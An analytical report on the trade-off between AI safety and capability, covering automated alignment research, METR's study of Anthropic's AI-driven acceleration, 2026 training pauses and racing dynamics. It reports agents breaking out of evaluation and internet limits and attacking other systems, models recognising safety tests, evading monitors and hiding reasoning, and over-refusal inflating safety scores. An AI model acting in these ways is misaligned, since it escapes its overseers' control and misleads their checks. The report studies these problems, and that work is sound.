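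Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 lost about 63 per cent of their variety in creative writing, yet a judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. The RL-Zero version kept nearly all its variety but won only about half of its comparisons. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) found that training after the base stage improved both quality and originality, which it measured by how little the text copied from the training data.

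The lost variety may matter more than these results suggest for a search that makes thousands of attempts. Suppose one model has a 1 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while another always solves the same half of the problems and never the rest. The second model is far better with one attempt per problem, but with 300 independent attempts the first solves about 95 per cent of the problems while the second still solves half. Karouzos and colleagues cite an experiment by Yue and colleagues in which base models overtook versions trained with rewards when both could try many times.

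It isn't clear how serious or how permanent the loss is. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a prominent claim that language models all give much the same answers. The original study had compared the models' answers with answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to differ more. Under a fairer comparison, a smaller effect remained, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the "hivemind" is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Karouzos and colleagues had concluded that nothing done after training can solve the problem on its own, but the only such change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning.

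Developers can also preserve variety during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps rare but good answers among the training examples. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for exploring less familiar choices and reports more varied output at about the same quality.

### Safer and just as capable?

Strong reasoning and safety can go together. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models, and the three safest were all reasoning models. The comparison doesn't show whether safety training reduced their reasoning ability, because nobody knows how well they would have reasoned without it. According to the same study, training after the base stage, and training on another model's answers, may weaken safety.

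In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), AI agents looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each kind, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with two to seven billion parameters. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared their results. The experiment compared the models before and after this training.

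The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect safety score. They also improved safety on tests the agents had never seen and on larger models. In its summary of the study, Anthropic wrote that the agents had found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities".

The paper's appendix is less favourable. The researchers tested each method with 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions, such as a required format. They rejected a method only if the model's likely range of scores on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's range. With so few questions, a model could lose up to about 11 points and still pass.

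| Test | Result for the ten best methods |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Level or higher for eight |
| Mathematics | Level or higher for seven; down 10 points for reward hacking and 5 for social bias |
| Following instructions | Lower for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them |

Each fall in instruction-following could be due to chance, but if there were no real loss and the ten results were independent, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The results aren't fully independent, since all used the same prompts and some used the same model, but a real loss is still the most likely explanation. The results section in an earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, stated that the methods preserve general capability, which the later version changed to "largely preserves".

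In one write-up, an agent suggests that the loss occurs because a model that learns to resist pressure in a prompt may also learn to ignore any text added to a question, including legitimate instructions about format. The agent added examples to prevent this, but the best method against deception still lowered the instruction-following score by about ten points.

In a side experiment, much of the apparent safety came from models refusing almost everything. Agents had to make a model resist disguised harmful requests, and a separate check rejected methods that made it refuse too many harmless ones. On one safety test, the rejected methods closed 80.1 per cent of the gap and the accepted ones closed 28.6 per cent. In the most extreme case, a model complied with only 6 per cent of harmless requests, where the check required 58 per cent.

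### A precedent from image recognition

Image recognition researchers have had a similar dispute. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) recounts that training classifiers to be robust, so that slight changes to an image don't change their answer, often made them less accurate on ordinary images. A comparison of 18 networks found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that the conflict is unavoidable in a case they constructed. Each example has one strong clue, which points to the right label with probability *p*. It also has many weak clues, which are almost worthless individually but together identify the label nearly perfectly. An attacker can shift every clue slightly. This is enough to turn all the weak clues around, but not the strong one. If a classifier is wrong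 on a share δ of ordinary examples, its accuracy under attack is at most

δ · *p*/(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.95, a classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on ordinary examples can be at most 19 per cent accurate under attack. One that uses only the strong clue is 95 per cent accurate with or without an attack, so in this case the more robust classifier is four percentage points less accurate on ordinary examples.

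In 2020, Yang and colleagues argued that real image collections don't force this conflict. In the collections they examined, images of different classes were more than twice as far apart as the attacker could move any of them. A known image that the attacker has moved is therefore still closer to its original than to any image of another class, so a classifier that gives every image the label of its nearest known example would still label it correctly. The conflict in the constructed case arises because the attacker can make one class look like the other. The theorem therefore depends on an overlap between classes, much as Scrivens's limit on safety tests does.

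Training may still fail to find a classifier that is both accurate and robust on new images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) found that the loss of accuracy shrank as the number of labelled images grew, and suggested that it could disappear with unlimited data. Developers with limited data can still choose how much accuracy to give up for robustness. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), Zhang, Xing and colleagues divided a classifier's errors under attack into ordinary mistakes and correct answers that a small change can flip. Their training method lets developers set the weight given to the second kind, and it won a competition with about 2,000 entries.

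The theorem still holds for the constructed case, but it doesn't show that robustness must reduce accuracy on real images. In practice, robustness often does reduce accuracy, by an amount that depends on the data and the training method. Researchers made progress by checking whether real images met the theorem's assumptions and by measuring the loss of accuracy with more data. More reports of lost accuracy wouldn't have resolved the question, since both sides already agreed that such losses were common. A comparable test for language models would repeat the *Safety Tax* experiment with more and better safety examples to see whether the loss of capability shrinks towards zero.

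### What carries over to systems that modify themselves

Most of these figures measure how much capability a model loses when its weights are changed so that it refuses harmful requests. A self-modifying agent may instead work under an external constraint, such as the guard that keeps the coding agent in its project folder. The guard does not change the weights, so the alignment tax is little help in estimating how much capability the guard takes away. The figures are more relevant to safety training and safety instructions inside the agent, though even there the loss may be small. SE-Agent, for example, fixed as many bugs with a safety instruction as without it.

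For a system that improves repeatedly, it also matters whether a safety constraint reduces capability once or in every round. The system might soon make up a single loss of seven points. But if its capability grew by 9 per cent per round with the constraint and 10 per cent without it, the constrained system would be about 37 per cent less capable than the unconstrained one after 50 rounds. None of the experiments on ordinary models measures this repeated loss. A check as coarse as the one Chen and colleagues used could also allow bio-creep, the build-up of small losses from round to round.

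The automated researchers kept making progress as their ideas narrowed, although less varied proposals might also slow a self-improving system. Of their methods for reducing sycophancy, 98 per cent used the same basic technique, and the scores still rose. In two further runs, the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, and the best scores were at least as high as before. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, however, the novel method did better against power seeking and worse against sycophancy.

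Chen and colleagues also tested something closer to an AI training its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of that model's alignment training. In about 60 hours, this training data closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The researchers rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests. The experiment covered only ten known failures and one successor, and it didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training.

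Chen and colleagues expect such work to get slower as failures become harder to observe. A failure that appears only after days of independent work takes days to test for, while feedback on capability usually comes sooner. A gate that waited for safety results would then delay development even if it didn't make the successor less capable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of the opposite danger, that the research looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then accept the successor without delay, wrongly believing it was safe.

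## What AI laboratories have observed in their own development

In the experiments above, researchers chose the systems and ran most of them for a few days or weeks. AI companies have a longer record because AI systems already do much of the work of building the companies' next models. The companies have sometimes stopped that work for safety reasons. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from the companies themselves. The main exception is a study by the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

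### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. They asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it soon. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency gains, internal surveys, counts of code written, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with staff. It withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's account at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

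METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main measurement that METR could publish uses an index that combines many benchmark results into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A year now brings as much progress as 18 months used to at the lower end of that interval, and almost as much as 34 months did at the upper end.

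METR's figure for the acceleration depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released and outsiders can't test. Including those models makes it higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had reported in its documentation for a released model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Mowshowitz finds the acceleration convincing, but he grants that someone who looked only at public models could argue that capabilities jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, without a lasting change in the speed of progress.

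METR also says its estimate could be too high. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's summary, the index favours tasks whose results are easy to verify, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. If the earlier rate was 20 per cent below normal, for example, an acceleration of 1.9 falls to about 1.5. The estimate could also be too low, because the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

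High scores on verifiable tasks can mislead. In March 2026, METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written bug fixes that passed SWE-bench's automatic tests (METR, *Notes*). Passing the tests is a proxy for the quality of a fix, which maintainers can judge more accurately.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. It attributes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considers that number very uncertain. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI, instead of twice. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

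Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. For example, if AI does half of a project 12 times as fast and the other half is waiting for experiments to finish, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

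Counts of code have a similar problem. The news site The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents, but that the company says this almost certainly overstates their productivity gain. In a May 2026 survey on AI use by METR (2026), respondents said AI tripled their speed but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates for value, possibly because they knew of research in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

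The newsletter Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, raises a different objection. METR ruled out only training compute as an alternative explanation, but AI companies have also enormously increased their spending on inference compute, which runs finished models. Much of the speed-up may therefore come from paying for more AI assistants. This is consistent with METR's finding that AI caused most of the acceleration, but it suggests that progress would slow if the money ran out.

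In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model the process as a set of feedback loops. Each step in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1 per cent, and the strength of the loop depends on the product of these elasticities. In a simplified example, a model that is 10 per cent better raises research output by 6 per cent, and the extra research makes the next model 4 per cent better than it would otherwise have been. The elasticities are 0.6 and about 0.67, so their product is 0.4. The original gain of 10 per cent then leads to further gains of 4 per cent, 1.6 per cent and so on, which soon fade. If the product were above 1, each gain would lead to a larger one, and the process could drive itself.

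Cunningham and colleagues estimate, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that the loops are not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, though they seem to be getting stronger. This estimate is compatible with METR's result, because AI can double the speed of research without setting off ever larger gains. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its assessment of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

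### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions freely and say which ones depended on missing evidence. It acknowledges that the public now has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. METR's researchers also disagreed about how to interpret what they saw.

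In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He gave two reasons for them: the details are commercially sensitive, and they could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The second reason is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell whether a given redaction was necessary or just convenient for Anthropic.

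Earlier disclosures give some reason for caution about what companies report without such a check. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a small survey with loosely framed questions. METR later judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration under way at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

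### Anthropic's threshold and its index

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which roughly means that AI's help has doubled the pace at which capabilities improve. In the autumn of 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, the company told investors in an amended prospectus that it might soon meet this threshold. In a second amendment, dated 10 November, it said that it had. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. On 9 November, the company had written in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model probably did not meet the threshold. This is consistent with the second amendment, which concerned the direction of the company's research rather than a single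 model.

In the first amendment, Anthropic also admitted that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to notice one in future, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. Such delays weaken any safety rule that takes effect at a threshold, because the rule protects nobody until someone realises that the company has crossed it. Basing decisions on expected models reduces the danger of noticing too late, but it makes those decisions depend on a forecast.

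Anthropic also has an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share at 26 per cent for August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The index is a self-assessment, because Anthropic chose the definition and used its own models to rate the work. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of the research by the middle of 2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation relies on a short series, and the projects Claude took over first may have been the easiest to hand over.

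### AI as an input and AI in charge

None of this is yet a closed loop, in which an AI plans and builds its successor and the successor does the same. METR's interviewees said AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. According to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

Hyperdimensional distinguishes between weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for building more railways. In strong recursion, the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. The writer considers METR's study good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no sign of the strong kind. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people at Anthropic usually specify such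 tasks, guided by goals that managers have set. He works for a competing laboratory that also uses AI to build AI, so he has an interest in keeping weak recursion legal, but the distinction is still useful.

The distinction is mainly about control and doesn't settle how fast capabilities will grow. The feedback loops that Cunningham and colleagues describe could in principle become self-sustaining while people still approved every step. Hyperdimensional itself predicts that weak recursion could bring faster progress than anyone has seen so far.

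Control can also pass to the AI without anyone deciding that it should. Conitzer compares the people who approve an AI's proposals to a judge deciding on bail after a computer program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". Even an experienced judge in a familiar setting may hesitate to overrule the program. A researcher would be in a much weaker position to overrule a more capable AI that says its design for an even more capable successor is safe.

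Anthropic told investors that it doesn't currently expect to be able to safely use Claude to design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, and that it may change its safety policy to preserve human control. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher, which it aims to have by March 2028.

### What the pauses cost

Safety concerns delayed some of this work in 2026. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents went outside the limits of a security evaluation and attacked another company's systems. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The pause applied to reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

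A broader pause followed in September, after an agent in a training run got past a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India gives this account in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, while the Associated Press linked the pause to incidents earlier in the summer. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Reuters, had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

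On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. A month earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had entered other organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

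These delays are real drawbacks of safety measures, but it's hard to say how much they slowed progress. Two weeks is about 4 per cent of a year, and OpenAI's August pause covered only some of its training. Nobody outside the company knows what the paused runs would have achieved, or whether its researchers used the time for other work. Shelving a release costs a company income but needn't slow its research, because it can still use the model internally. At Anthropic, the models behind the acceleration METR measured were unreleased.

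OpenAI and Anthropic paused after their agents had got past limits that were supposed to hold, or had worked under misconfigured limits. They didn't pause because they had found a safe design that was too weak to be useful. With better isolation, the same training might have continued without interruption. The delays therefore show how much safety slowed development with the methods of 2026. They are not evidence that a better method couldn't reduce the delay, or that a safe system must eventually stop improving.

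Such delays could become more serious if AI speeds up the building of models more than the checking. Suppose a company needs eight weeks to build each new model and two weeks to check it, so that the checks take up 20 per cent of the cycle. If AI cuts the building time to two weeks and the checks still take two, they take up half the cycle and halve the speed of progress. Anthropic described a version of this problem to investors when it warned that AI could speed up the development of models beyond the company's ability to develop, test and put in place suitable safeguards. AI may also speed up the checks, as the experiment with automated alignment researchers suggests, and their share of the cycle could then stay the same or fall.

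### Are newer models harder to oversee?

Checks could also take longer or become less informative because the models themselves change. METR's researchers had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability, and reported in November 2026 that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. The models often notice that a test environment looks fake, or that a task is bait for bad behaviour. A successor that recognises a safety test might behave well only there, which is a problem for any gate that relies on such tests. The statistical guarantees described earlier also assume that test tasks represent real ones. The finding doesn't show that the models use this ability to deceive anyone.

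People can also look for warning signs in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This reasoning is monitorable to the extent that a human or AI reader can tell from it what the model will do. OpenAI has said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September 2026, is less monitorable. If this became a trend, capability would be rising while one method of supervision got worse, as defenders of the original argument would expect. But one model can't establish a trend, and the cause might be a training method that developers could change.

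METR's smaller experiments had mixed results. In one, researchers trained four models on a small set of examples in which the models had to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. On unfamiliar tasks, the models then followed 8.8 per cent of such instructions, up from 2.9 per cent. A model with this skill could perhaps keep a plan out of its written reasoning, but 8.8 per cent is still low. In August 2025, METR had found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all struggled to evade monitors. In another study, it found that small models could learn to evade larger ones, but that monitors caught hidden work more easily when the work was difficult.

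A guard that checks actions, like the coding agent's folder guard, doesn't have to rely on written reasoning. METR has built a basic monitor that can block individual actions during tests. METR has also published the claims that must hold for the monitor to work, the evidence for each, and the remaining gaps.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that a safety case should come before a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. This timing makes sense if models can cause harm during training, as the incidents of 2026 suggest. But developers can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so they would have to argue from earlier models and from the safeguards around the training run. The argument from safeguards may be more reliable, because it doesn't require predicting the new model's goals.

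### When a rival faces the same choice

A company that decides to slow down also has to consider what its competitors will do. Conitzer analyses this as a game between two players, which might be companies or countries. Each decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1, and each process started does expected damage of *r* to both players. Conitzer first assumes that the damage adds up if both start, then considers the opposite extreme, in which a second process adds no further damage. This would be the case if either all such processes end in disaster or none do.

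The table shows what one player can expect.

| The player's choice | Rival starts | Rival doesn't start |
|---|---|---|
| Start, if damage adds up | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| Start, if damage doesn't add up | 1 − *r* | 1 − *r* |
| Don't start | −*r* | 0 |

When damage adds up, starting changes a player's result by 1 − *r* whatever the rival does. If *r* is 1/4, both players start, and both are better off than if neither had. If *r* is 3/4, each player still gains by starting, but both end up with −1/2 instead of the 0 they would have had if neither had started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the choice that is best for each player leaves both worse off. If *r* is 3/2, starting hurts the player who does it, so neither has a reason to start.

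The result changes if the damage is the same whether one player starts or both do. A player whose rival has already started then gains 1 by joining in, however large *r* is, because the damage will happen anyway. When *r* is 3/2, two outcomes are then stable. If neither player has started, neither wants to be first. If both have started, neither gains by stopping alone, although both would be better off if they stopped together.

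Conitzer illustrates this with two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, one candle will burn it down, so a neighbour who expects the other to light candles may as well light some too. It would be strange to end up in this situation on purpose, but they might drift into it if they had always lit tiny candles and the shops suddenly sold only large ones. He suggests that AI companies could be in a similar position, since each is used to the others pressing ahead.

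He thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes. If a second process adds half as much damage as the first and *r* is 3/2, a player whose rival has already started would gain 1 by joining and suffer another 3/4, so it would still join. The trap therefore doesn't require a second process to be harmless.

Competition can make a moderate trade-off between safety and capability look like an impossibility. Suppose a safety gate slows a company's progress by 10 per cent. After a year, the company is about five weeks behind a rival that doesn't use the gate. If customers and investors all go to whoever has the best model, those five weeks could ruin it. Its managers might say that nobody can build safe AI and stay in business, and under those conditions they could be right, even though the gate works and still slows progress by just 10 per cent. If the rival had to use the same gate,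 neither company would fall behind.

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in the version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that its business will lose to rivals unless it "closes the loop" of self-improvement. He also interprets the prospectus to mean that most of the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September would have to apply to the whole industry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

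How the companies could escape depends on which game they are playing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with *r* at 3/4, a company gains 1/4 by starting even if it is certain that its rival will hold back, so assurances aren't enough, but a penalty of more than 1/4 for starting would be. In the flammable house with *r* at 3/2, a company that knows its rival won't start doesn't want to start either, so reliable inspections might be enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit outside evaluators, who could provide that assurance if they are allowed to report enough of what they see.

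Conitzer's numbers are illustrations, and he doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to estimate *r*. In his working group on conditions for self-improvement, some members pictured a stronger version of today's AI that mostly stays in the digital world, while others expected AI that runs factories and builds robots, or AI whose ideas people couldn't follow at all. Two companies with such different expectations might each act rationally and still fail to agree, because one that puts *r* at 1/4 would think the race worth running, while one that puts it at 3/2 would think it could lead to disaster.
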